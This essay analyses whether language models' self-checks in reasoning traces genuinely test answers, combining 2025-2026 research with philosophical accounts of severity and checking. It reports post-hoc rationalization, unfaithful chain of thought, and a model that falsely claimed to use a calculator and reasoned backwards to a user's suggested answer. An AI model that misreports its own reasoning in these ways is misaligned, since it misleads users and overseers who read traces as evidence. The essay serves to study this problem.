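# What makes a check genuine: the power to detect errors versus changed answers

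## Checking an answer one already has

Checking an answer means looking at it again to find out whether it is right. People often do this with answers that came to them quickly. A mechanic who suspects a worn belt from the sound of an engine, for example, opens the hood to look. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce text that follows the same pattern. A model will state an answer, write that it should double-check, go over the working and return to its original answer.

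Somebody who has settled on an answer can go looking for reasons to keep it, and the result may read exactly like a check. This is called rationalization. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, distinguish justifying an answer from deriving it. They add that rationalizing need not make the text look worse or the final answer less accurate, so a reader cannot detect it by looking for clumsy reasoning or wrong results.

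### The parts of a trace

Many models write out their working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give a final answer. A long trace often contains several answers. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) use "candidate answer" for an answer that appears partway through the trace, and "reflection" for the text between one candidate and the next. A self-check is a step in which a reasoner re-examines one of its own answers or steps.

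Researchers identify self-checks in different ways. Kang and colleagues count any text after a candidate answer. The classification prompt in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) is stricter and counts a step only if it explicitly monitors, evaluates or revises the model's own reasoning. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) counts any output that contains a phrase from a list that includes "let me verify", "hold on" and "wait". These methods locate checks but don't determine what the checks did.

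In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped, sentence by sentence, 1,260 traces from five models answering mathematics, science and debating questions. Each trace contained an average of 19.1 checks of a single step in mid-argument and 6.1 checks of the whole answer.

Here is an invented trace, much shorter than a real one. Someone has asked a model whether 397 is a prime number.

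> 397 looks prime, so probably yes. Let me check. It is odd, its digits add up to 19, and it does not end in 5. Dividing by 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 leaves a remainder each time. So 397 is prime.

The candidate answer is the "probably yes" in the first sentence. The self-check starts at "Let me check", and the final answer is the same as the candidate. It happens to be correct. The list of divisors is complete because the next prime is 23, and 23 times 23 is more than 397.

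### Two readings of the same words

The model may have tested an initial guess. If so, it actually did the divisions, either on the page or in its internal computation, and any of them could have left no remainder and shown the answer to be wrong. Or the model may have already settled on "yes" and then produced the kind of sentences that usually follow "let me check".

The number 391 looks as prime as 397, but it is 17 times 23. A model that tests its intuition will reach 17, find no remainder and change its answer, while one that rationalizes will either stop at 13 or write that every division leaves a remainder. On 397, though, the two models could write identical traces.

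Starting with an answer is not a fault in itself, since checking an intuition also starts that way. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) could often predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before the reasoning trace began. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found early commitment mostly on easier questions. But an early answer is consistent with both genuine checking and after-the-fact justification.

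The text of a reasoning trace need not reveal whether a model worked out its answer or rationalized one it was given. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model built to rationalize. The researchers trained it on the same ordinary traces as a baseline model, but changed the prompt to give the correct answer and ask for plausible reasoning to support it. This was a laboratory construction, so it doesn't show how often rationalization happens in ordinary use.

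Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, found the same ambiguity in models that nobody had trained for the purpose. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, such as a remark that an expert favors option A. A model that answers A might have chosen it without the hint, which they call "aligned", or might have switched to it from another option because of the hint, which they call "motivated". They had to ask the question again without the hint to tell which. GPT-5-nano tried to sort the cases by reading the full traces, but it did worse than a detector trained on the answering model's internal activity at the end of the trace. GPT-5-nano is a small model, and a more capable one might narrow the gap, but some of what separates the two cases is evidently missing from the text, or at least hard to get from it.

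Researchers with access to a model's internals can sometimes see directly whether it did the calculation it reports. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, handled three maths problems. Asked for the square root of 0.64, it computed the root of 64 and used that. Asked for the cosine of 23423, which it cannot work out directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the researchers saw no sign of a calculation. In the third problem, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and reported a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning ended at the new one. No suggestion changed its correct result for the square root, although it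 second-guessed itself along the way. These examples were hand-picked, and the researchers began with a clear guess about what they would find.

No hint or planted suggestion is necessary either. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models in separate conversations whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model argued for "yes" both times. Each argument is coherent enough on its own, and only a reader who sees both can tell that at least one must be defending a conclusion the model did not draw from the facts.

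Keeping an answer out of the written reasoning does not reduce its influence. Peng and colleagues had a model write reasoning towards an answer it could see, and told it not to reveal that answer until the end. The answer's own words then appeared less often in the trace, but its influence on the writing grew, as measured by how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next word. They attribute this to the model having to keep track of an answer in order to avoid it.

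The wording of a self-check still gives some evidence of whether the step being checked is correct. In the mathematics and science traces that Lee and colleagues studied, steps that reasoning models went on to affirm were correct 78.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.2 percent when the models voiced uncertainty and 45.6 percent when they expressed doubt or denial. (Another model judged whether the steps were correct.) But a model could produce this pattern without testing any steps, by approving easy ones and expressing doubt about hard ones. The percentages also describe thousands of steps together, so they can't show that any particular check was sound.

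A check can also be correct without affecting the answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered numbers in the text leading up to a self-check and then had the model answer from the altered trace. In two of their examples, the check was still correct, but the model followed it to the right answer in only one. In the other, it ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. They call steps with almost no influence on the answer "decorative".

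A model can also correct an error without writing "let me check." Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. A model may miscalculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then continue with the correct value, 13, without mentioning the error.

This matters most to people who read traces as evidence of how a model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought methods, dating from April 2024 to June 2025, and had a language model sort them by how much each relied on traces as explanations. In 21.7 percent of the papers, and in 14 of the 35 medical ones, a central claim depended on the trace showing how the model actually reasoned. These shares are rough because the sorting was automatic and the medical sample is small, but the practice is clearly common. Such readers will find the self-check the most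 reassuring part of the trace, because it looks like a second opinion. If it is a rationalization, they have treated one guess as two pieces of evidence. Similarly, an engineer who diagnoses a model's mistakes from its trace may spend a week repairing a step that had no part in the failure.

### Outcomes and rates

Since the words do not settle the matter, one can look at the results. Checking an answer has four basic outcomes: a right answer stays (right kept), a wrong answer stays (wrong kept), the right answer replaces a wrong one (wrong corrected), or a wrong answer replaces the right one (right spoiled). Kang and colleagues sort reflections in this way and add a fifth case, in which one wrong answer replaces another. They call a check "confirmatory" if the answer stays the same and "corrective" if a wrong answer becomes right.

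It helps to keep the verdict apart from the repair. *LUMOS* (2026) scores the verdict alone: the answer is right or wrong, the model accepts or rejects it, and that again makes four combinations. Three rates summarize a checker's record:

- The answer-change rate is the share of all self-checks after which the answer differs from the one checked.
- The detection rate is the share of wrong answers or steps that a check rejects.
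- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers or steps that a check rejects.

If every rejection leads to a new answer, the three are tied together:

answer-change rate = (share of answers that are wrong × detection rate) + (share that are right × false-alarm rate)

A checker's detection rate has to be read alongside its false alarm rate, because a checker that rejects everything detects every error. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for open models judging their own answers to mathematics, science and common-sense problems. With a single verdict per answer, the models rejected 68.3 percent of their wrong answers and 33.1 percent of their right ones. When the researchers collected nine verdicts per answer and rejected an answer if any one verdict was negative, detection rose to 94.6 percent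 and false alarms to 69.1 percent. When they required all nine to be negative, detection fell to 34.7 percent and false alarms to 5.4 percent.

A model that rejects a wrong answer may also fail to correct it. In the single-verdict version, the models revised the answers they had rejected, but only 6.2 percent of the initially wrong answers ended up right, while 10.9 percent of the initially right ones ended up wrong.

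### Four checkers

An invented example makes the criteria for a genuine check easier to compare. A solver gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. Half of each group are favored, meaning the checker wants or is rewarded to confirm them. That makes 40 favored and 40 unfavored right answers, and 10 of each among the wrong ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that every rejected wrong answer is replaced by the right one and every rejected right answer by a wrong one. The figures from Samanta and colleagues show that real repair is much less reliable.

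The careful checker rejects 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 4 of the 80 right ones. The empty checker writes "let me check" each time and rejects nothing. The weak checker rejects 4 wrong answers, 2 welcome and 2 unwelcome, along with 1 right answer. The partisan checker rejects 9 of the 10 unwelcome wrong answers and none of the 10 welcome wrong ones. It also rejects 4 right answers, all unwelcome.

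| Checker | Right kept | Wrong kept | Wrong corrected | Right spoiled | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Answer-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 76 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Empty | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weak | 79 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 1.25% | 5% |
| Partisan | 76 | 11 | 9 | 4 | 45% | 5% | 13% |

The partisan checker's 45 percent is the average of 90 percent on unwelcome errors and zero on welcome ones. It still has a higher final score than the weak checker, with 85 right answers to 83. Each of the four checkers leaves at least 76 right answers unchanged. Someone who sees only one of those unchanged answers, with a trace as neat as the one about 397, can't tell which checker wrote the trace.

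Five criteria could distinguish a genuine check from a sham. The first is whether the check changes answers. The second is whether it would have exposed an error if there had been one, regardless of whether the answer changed this time. The third is whether the checker's confidence rises after a favorable result and falls after an unfavorable one, by as much as the result warrants. The fourth is whether the checker gives welcome and unwelcome answers the same scrutiny. The fifth is whether the checker is trying to find out if the answer is right.

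## The view that a real check changes answers

People check answers to catch mistakes, and catching a mistake normally means changing the answer. The simplest test of a self-check is therefore whether it changes the answer. A step that never does so appears useless, since the reasoner could skip it and reach the same answer sooner.

This test also avoids the hard problems of working out what a checker intends and whether a language model intends anything at all. An observer only has to compare the answers before and after the check and count the changes. A checker that writes careful-sounding prose but never changes an answer scores zero.

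On this view, a checker who never changes anything is not really checking. A stronger version applies to each single check and holds that the check did nothing if the answer stayed the same. Researchers have mostly counted changes over many traces, but some also label individual checks by their results.

### How rarely answers change

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open reasoning models, which ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The questions came from five mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, from a hard American school competition, AMC, Olympiad Bench and the easier MATH-500. Another language model picked out each line that stated a candidate answer, and a program marked the candidates right or wrong. The researchers then compared each candidate with the next.

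More than 90 percent of the reflections confirmed the model's earlier answer, and mostly under 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. This pattern held for every model and benchmark tested. Between 16.8 and 47.8 percent of a model's output came after its first candidate answer, yet the final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones.

Kang and colleagues then asked why training on long, reflective traces improves models. They trained two models on traces cut off at the first, second, and so on up to the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total amount of text equal. Training on the longest traces beat training on the shortest by 4.05 points, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Training on examples of successful correction did not help the models correct wrong answers. The researchers varied the share of training traces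 that contained such an example from zero to 100 percent, and the chance that a right candidate would follow a wrong one stayed between 3.6 and 5.9 percent.

Checks made partway through an argument follow the same pattern. *Self-Verification Dilemma* reports that 85 to 95 percent of rechecks by four models confirmed what the model had already written. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 reasoning steps into seventeen types. They found that when models double-check after an answer, they mostly review their working and seldom look for the cause of a mistake or try another strategy.

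Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing such checks in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. They found that models give the first word of a reflection, often "Wait", a lower probability when the reflection is an affirming one. Blocking "Wait" whenever its probability was low shortened the output of five models by 8.4 to 18.7 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, which is good evidence that many checks are redundant.

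A redundant check can still be genuine, though, and some of this work doesn't separate redundant checks from ones that aren't genuine. *Self-Verification Dilemma* had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, sort rechecks into successful and unsuccessful ones, with written instructions that a check confirming the earlier result is "ALWAYS" unsuccessful. That label covers a model that recomputes a correct total and gets it again, which is the best possible result of checking a correct total, as well as a model that fails by approving a wrong one. Kang and colleagues' "confirmatory" category combines the same two outcomes, although they also record them separately.

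The label "unnecessary" makes some sense when the aim is to save computation. *The Self-Verification Dilemma* interrupted every recheck in three models with an instruction to move on, and average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points. When it interrupted only the rechecks that resembled earlier "unnecessary" ones, average accuracy changed by between -0.9 and +0.6 points and the traces were 8 to 9 percent shorter. This result is useful for deciding which checks are worth the computation. But a check can be genuine without changing anything, as when a pilot inspects the flaps before take-off and finds them correctly set.

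### What the change rate depends on

The formula for the answer-change rate shows why counting changes goes wrong. With *a* for the solver's accuracy, *d* for the checker's detection rate and *f* for its false-alarm rate, it becomes:

change rate = (1 − *a*)*d* + *af*

Suppose the careful checker, which rejects 80 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones, works with a solver that is right 98 percent of the time. Its change rate is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.5 percent. The weak checker rejects 20 percent of wrong answers and 1.25 percent of right ones. With a solver that is right 60 percent of the time, its change rate is 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.0125, or 8.75 percent. So the weak checker changes more answers, although it misses 80 percent of errors.

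The next table adds two extreme cases. A faultless checker rejects every wrong answer and no right ones, while a coin-tosser rejects half of all answers at random.

| Solver's accuracy | Careful | Weak | Faultless | Coin-tosser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 8.75% | 40% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 98% | 6.5% | 1.6% | 2% | 50% |

The coin-tosser has the highest change rate in every row, but its checks are useless. The faultless checker's change rate equals the solver's error rate, so if the solver is right 98 percent of the time, 98 of every 100 checks confirm the original answer. Change rates should therefore fall as solvers improve, even if the checking stays just as good.

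With an 80 percent accurate solver, a change rate of 20 percent could come from the careful checker, the faultless one, or one that catches no errors and rejects a quarter of the right answers. The change rate alone is not enough to determine both unknowns, *d* and *f*.

Sorting the changes into good and bad ones is of limited help in telling a careful checker from a weak one. On the original 100 answers, four out of five changes were improvements for both checkers. The careful checker missed 4 errors and the weak one missed 16, all among the answers they left unchanged.

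The careful checker lowers the 98 percent accurate solver's accuracy to 94.7 percent, because it corrects 1.6 answers in every 100 and spoils 4.9. Whether a checker improves the final score depends on how well it finds mistakes and how many right answers it could spoil.

### How many wrong first answers were corrected?

The published figures from Kang and colleagues also show how high the share of corrective reflections could have been. Qwen3-8B, one of the eight models, produced roughly 13,700 reflections, and about 735 of its 3,427 first answers were wrong. If it had corrected each of those once, without later undoing the correction, corrective reflections would still have made up only about 5 percent of the total. A figure under 2 percent looks less damning compared with that maximum.

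The ceiling is low partly because models check most on problems where their first answer is usually right. Magistral-Small, for example, averaged 9.3 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500, where 94 percent of its first answers were right, but fewer than four on the harder AIME 2024. The ceiling is much higher for a weaker solver. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got about 1,510 first answers wrong and produced about 7,700 reflections, which puts its ceiling near 20 percent. For that model, a corrective share of a few percent does mean that many errors survived.

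A better measure divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong. If accuracy rises from 80 to 82 percent, for example, the gain of 2 points is a tenth of the 20 points available. The table applies this measure to the accuracies Kang and colleagues give for each model. The first three columns of figures are averages over the five benchmarks.

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of wrong first answers corrected | Same, AIME 2024 only | Same, MATH-500 only |
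|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 0% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | -3% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 2% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 2% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 7% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 9% | 33% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 2% | 50% |
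| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 4% | 67% |

Overall, the models corrected only 7 to 19 percent of their wrong first answers. On AIME 2024 they corrected almost none, and one model's accuracy fell slightly, but on MATH-500 they seem to have corrected between 29 and 67 percent.

Extraction errors could account for a good part of the apparent recovery in the MATH-500 column. Human judges accepted about 94 percent of the candidate answers that the extracting model picked out. When that model mistakes an intermediate value for an answer, the program will usually mark it wrong, and the real answer that follows will then look like a correction. Only 5 to 16 percent of first answers on MATH-500 were wrong, so an extraction error rate of around 6 percent is large by comparison.

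These shares are also net figures, not detection rates. Each right answer changed to a wrong one cancels a correction, so the true share of corrections may be higher. If a model detects an error but replaces its answer with another wrong one, the shares don't count it. Some of the gains may also come from solving the problem again by a different route, since Kang and colleagues count everything after the first candidate as reflection. The table does show that the text after the first answer sometimes corrects a wrong one, and that on hard problems it usually does not.

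An experiment by the same team supports the same conclusion. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer cut its output by 29.9 percent and lowered its average accuracy from 84.7 to 80.9 percent. The team calls this drop modest, but the error rate rose from 15.3 to 19.1 percent, which is about a quarter more wrong answers.

### Checks after the model has settled

Another version of the argument relies on measurements taken inside the model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's activity partway through its computation into a probability for each possible next word. They tested nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks and recorded the probability of the correct answer after each written step. They counted a model as committed to that answer when the probability was above 0.3, and compared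 this with whether the answer had already appeared in the text. On average, the two measures agreed at only 61.9 percent of steps.

They call a step "confabulated" if the internal signal and the text disagree in this way and the probability of the correct answer changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. Confabulated steps made up 58.0 percent of the mismatches. Typically the model already leans towards the right answer but keeps writing as if it were still working. In one trace, the probability of the correct answer was above 0.8 from the first step, but the model wrote more than 30 further steps, including one that begins "Let me verify by tracing the path".

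That step looks like a check, and Li and colleagues considered the objection that confabulated steps might be genuine verification. They examined 314 cases containing 1,704 of these steps. The committed answer did not change during any of them, and in 90.1 percent of the steps the probability moved by less than 0.001. They argue that real verification would have led to a revision in at least some of the cases.

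The definition of a confabulated step excludes revisions, so their absence among these steps reflects how the steps were selected. A step counts as confabulated only if the signal stays flat, and a check that overturned the answer would have moved the signal sharply and put the step in another category. The answer's average probability across the 1,704 steps was 0.851. A rival answer could overtake it only after that probability fell below 0.5, which would take at least 18 steps at less than 0.02 per step, and the average case had only 5.4.

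The choice of signal is a separate problem, because the signal measures the probability of the correct answer. When it is high and stable, the model is already leaning towards the right answer, which a perfect checker would leave alone. In the formula, *a* is then 1 and the change rate reduces to the false-alarm rate *f*, which is ideally zero. Measuring how often these models catch mistakes would require cases where they had settled on a wrong answer.

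The signal's near-total flatness is more interesting than the lack of revisions, since one might expect a real check to produce at least some wavering. But wavering is a change in confidence, and *Reasoning Theater* by Boppana and colleagues has more direct evidence on that.

Li and colleagues also intervened on the traces, in tests that could have contradicted their claim. In the truncation test, they cut a trace at a confabulated step and had the model answer immediately. For comparison, they cut the same trace one or two steps away, or at a random step. Over 2,088 traces, answers were 2.8 points more accurate after cutting at the confabulated step than after cutting nearby, and 7.8 points more accurate than after cutting at random. In the text-replacement test, they overwrote only a confabulated step, using text from an unrelated trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points over 1,733 traces, a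 difference that chance could easily produce. Overwriting other steps lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

The replacement test is good evidence that the final answer did not depend on the words in those steps. The truncation test is weaker evidence because it cut each trace where the correct answer was most probable, which favors that cut over a random one. It also compared shortened traces with each other, not with complete ones. Neither test can distinguish an empty check from a successful check of a right answer, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. Telling them apart requires an error for the check to find, and other researchers have introduced one by corrupting the trace before a self-check.

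The truncation results also vary by task. Cutting at a confabulated step, rather than nearby, raised accuracy by about 8 points on two sets of logic and tracking puzzles and by 4.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. It had no detectable effect on MATH-500 (-0.3 points) or on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (-0.6 points). On PrOntoQA, a test of formal logic, replacing the text of confabulated steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so the supposedly idle text did affect the answers there. Li and colleagues suggest that on tasks where the model is still computing its answer, the cut removes useful work. Most of the evidence about confirmatory checks comes from mathematics, where cutting had no detectable effect, so the two lines of evidence support each other less than they first appear to.

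Li and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusions than in the argument about the 314 cases. They use "confabulated" to describe the timing of a step and do not strongly claim that the step serves no purpose. They also acknowledge that their signal can miss an answer the model represents across several words. In one trace, the model had already written out the inequality that gives a minimum of 16, but the signal stayed at zero until the model stated the number. They tested only open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their main conclusion, that a trace is an unreliable guide to when a model formed its answer, does not depend on the steps being sham checks.

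### Changes for better and worse

Models can change their answers when prompted. Li and colleagues added a line beginning "Wait, let me verify each step" to finished traces and had the models write a correction. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, went from zero to 40 percent correct on 40 GPQA-Diamond questions, but fell from 87.5 to 65.0 percent on PrOntoQA. If a check is real whenever it changes answers, then the check was real on both benchmarks.

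In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first solution in a trace with later ones that the model produced unprompted, for five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. In all ten combinations of model and benchmark, a wrong later solution followed a right first one more often than a right one followed a wrong one. Excluding cases where both were right, the first pattern occurred 13.0 to 21.2 percent of the time and the second 0.9 to 7.1 percent.

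This seems to conflict with the small net gains that Kang and colleagues measured, probably because Jiang and colleagues judged the later solutions, whereas Kang and colleagues judged the model's final answer. A model can try a second method, get it wrong and still go back to its first answer. Both teams found that corrections are rare on hard questions, with later solutions correcting only about 1 to 8 percent of wrong first ones in Jiang and colleagues' figures.

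Visible edits are an even less reliable sign of a real check. When Jiang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B that its earlier reasoning contained an error, it sometimes reworded the passage and then continued with the same faulty logic. They call this "fake correction", and it accounted for 32.4 percent of responses during the first solution and 64.2 percent during later ones. Any count of changes should therefore include only changes to the answer.

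Changes of strategy are no more reliable as a sign of insight. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million traces from small models for places where the model switched approaches. They found such shifts in about 6.3 percent of traces, and those traces tended to be less accurate than the rest. The shifts may not have caused the errors, since a model may switch because it is already struggling with the problem. But when the researchers told a model to reconsider answers it had been especially uncertain about, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.41 points. This is roughly what the formula would predict, because uncertain answers are more often wrong, so reconsidering them offers more errors to correct and fewer right answers to spoil.

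Chen and colleagues got a similar result from 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct itself. When they explicitly prompted it to reflect more deeply, it corrected 43 of them. This is fair evidence that the original checks were poor, since the model was capable of finding most of the errors they missed. Deeper reflection might also have made the model abandon some right answers, but the result gives no false-alarm rate because it covers only answers already known to be wrong.

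Answer changes are still worth counting, because a changed answer proves that the checker does not simply approve everything. If an answer key is available, the changes also show which errors the model corrected and which right answers it replaced with wrong ones.

A run of unchanged answers can also reveal a poor checker, if the answers were wrong. A checker that detects only 20 percent of errors would approve 20 wrong answers in a row about 1 percent of the time (0.8^20), assuming it catches or misses each one independently. Someone who sees a checker approve 20 known errors can therefore reasonably conclude that its detection rate is below 20 percent. Twenty approvals of right answers would not support this conclusion, because a faultless checker would also approve them all.

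The view fails most clearly when applied to a single check. Suppose a model first answers that 391 and 397 are both prime, then checks each by carrying out the same divisions. It will change its answer about 391 and keep its answer about 397. It would be strange to call only the first check real when the procedure was identical. Whether the check of 397 was real depends on what the model would have done if one of the divisions had left no remainder. Philosophers have studied this question under the names of severity and sensitivity.

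## The view that a real check would have exposed an error

Severity is the probability that a test would have found a claim flawed if it were flawed. The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, but Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, gave it this meaning. She developed the idea for scientific experiments but means it to cover any inference that can go wrong. By this standard, a self-check is real if it would probably have exposed an error, had there been one. The check that 397 is prime was real if the same procedure would have shown that 391 is not prime.

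### Weak and strong severity

Mayo (2022), in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing*, states a weak and a strong form of the requirement. In the weak form, a result that agrees with a claim is no evidence for it if nobody has done much that could have revealed the claim's flaws. In the strong form, a claim gains support if a test that was highly capable of finding its flaws finds few or none.

*The Safe, the Sensitive, and the Severely Tested* (Gardiner and Zaharatos, 2022) illustrates the weak form with a mathematics exam that gives full marks to anyone who writes their name on the front. Good and bad students get the same mark, so the mark is no evidence of ability, even for an excellent student. A high mark is evidence of ability only if a bad student would probably fail the exam. The empty checker is like this exam because it approves every answer. The weak form is enough to dismiss the empty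 checker, but we need the strong form to credit the careful checker for the 76 right answers it left unchanged.

How severe a test is depends on the claim as well as the test. In an example from *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), 100 readings of water temperature average 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1 degree. If the true mean were 150 or lower, the average would be below 152 at least about 98 percent of the time, so the claim that the mean is above 150 passes with a severity of about 0.98. The same readings give a severity of 0.84 for "above 151" and 0.16 for "above 153". Self-checks work the same way. A rough estimate that the answer should be near 400 is a severe check for a misplaced decimal point, but it can't catch an error in the last digit.

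A poorly tested claim may still be true. Mayo describes a drug company whose trial has disappointing results. Its analysts divide the patients by sex, employment history and so on, and try different measures of lung function, until some group appears to have benefited. This search would probably turn up an apparent benefit even if the drug did nothing, so the claim that the drug helps that group is poorly tested, even if it is true. By the same reasoning, a check that would not have exposed an error isn't a real check, even if the answer is right.

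### Knowing without having checked

The philosopher Guido Melchior reached a similar condition by asking how checking differs from knowing in his book *Knowing and Checking* (2019). He started from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which he summarizes in *Précis on Knowing and Checking* (Melchior, 2022). For Nozick, a true belief must meet two further conditions to count as knowledge. It must be sensitive, meaning that the person would not hold it if it were false. It must also meet adherence, meaning that the person would still hold it if things were slightly different and it were still true. Nozick judges what would happen by considering the nearest possible worlds, which are the ways things could have been that differ least from how they are.

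Melchior applies sensitivity to methods instead of beliefs. On his account, a person has checked that *p* is true by a method *M* if and only if:

1. the person intentionally used *M* to determine whether *p* is true;
2. *M* is a suitable method, which above all means a sensitive one: in the nearest possible worlds where *p* is false and the person uses *M* to determine whether *p* is true, *M* does not indicate that *p* is true;
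3. *M* accurately indicated that *p* is true.

The second condition excludes methods that give random verdicts, methods that always give the wrong verdict, and "monotonous" methods, which give the same verdict whatever the truth. The coin-tosser is random and the empty checker is monotonous.

A monotonous method can still involve a lot of work. Melchior discusses "bootstrapping", which means using a source to establish its own reliability. A driver who confirms a fuel gauge by reading it ten more times will always conclude that the gauge is right. A self-check has the same fault if it starts from the same misreading of the question as the original answer.

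A case from the philosopher Ernest Sosa illustrates the difference between knowing and checking. Someone in a high-rise drops a bag of trash down the chute and believes it will soon be in the basement. Bags almost never get stuck, so this person seems to know where the bag will end up. But the person would believe the same thing even if this bag had snagged, so the belief is not sensitive.

Sosa's case counts against Nozick's theory of knowledge, but it fits Melchior's theory of checking well. As *Checking and the Argument from Inquiry* points out, the person knows that the bag reached the basement but has not checked. Going down and looking in the bin would be a check, because the bag would not be there if it had got stuck.

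An answer can be very likely, or even known, without anyone having checked it. If a solver is right 98 percent of the time, its next answer deserves trust because of that record, and a check that could not have exposed an error adds nothing. People can also check what they already know, as when a driver who knows that the car is locked double-checks to be certain.

Melchior's first condition excludes accidental discoveries. If the person goes to the basement for a bicycle and happens to notice the bag, they learn that it arrived but have not checked. The philosopher Kelly Becker doubts that intentions matter this much. In Becker's example, Bugs looks behind a tree to see whether Tom or Jerry is hiding there, and finds Tom. If someone later asks whether Daffy was there, Bugs can surely answer "No, I checked", though he never meant to look for Daffy. Melchior (2023), in *Replies to the Critics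 of Knowing and Checking*, regards this as a loose use of "checked". He argues that a scientist who discovers one thing while investigating another did not investigate what she discovered.

Mayo's requirement has no such condition. She also denies that a sincere search for flaws is enough, since a sincere search can still be poor. The rest of this section is about the method alone.

### How much a pass is worth

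Melchior's sensitivity condition is all-or-nothing, but real checkers catch some errors and miss others. Mayo (2023), in *Sensitivity and Severity*, would add a probability, so that a false claim would *probably* not have passed. With that change, the idea can be put in terms of the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*. A right answer passes with probability 1 − *f* and a wrong one with probability 1 − *d*. The ratio of the two measures how strongly a pass supports the answer:

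P(pass if right) / P(pass if wrong) = (1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*)

Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds before the check by this ratio gives the odds after it. If a solver is right 80 percent of the time, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. The careful checker passes 95 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, a ratio of 4.75. The odds after a pass are therefore 19 to 1, or a 95 percent chance that the answer is right.

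| Checker | P(pass if right) | P(pass if wrong) | Ratio | Confidence after a pass, from 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 | 0.95 |
| Weak | 0.9875 | 0.80 | 1.23 | 0.83 |
| Empty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Coin-tosser | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Counting gives the same results. The careful checker passes 80 of the 100 answers, and 76 of those are right. The weak checker passes 95, of which 79 are right.

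A checker that tosses a coin detects half of all errors and one that passes everything detects none, but a pass from either is no evidence that the answer is right. The same is true of a checker that rejects 80 percent of wrong answers if it also rejects 80 percent of right ones, because right and wrong answers are then equally likely to pass (a ratio of 1).

Sensitivity alone does not exclude this last checker, because the checker never indicates that a false answer is true. Nozick's adherence condition does exclude it, and so does Melchior's requirement that the method actually indicate that *p* is true. Mayo says that a method that often fails to affirm true claims is a poor one, and she worries that philosophers who write about sensitivity pay too little attention to this.

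The false-alarm and detection rates that Samanta and colleagues measured show the trade-off in real models. With one verdict per answer, the ratio for a pass was 2.1. When a pass required all nine verdicts to be favorable, the ratio rose to 5.7, but the models then rejected most of their right answers.

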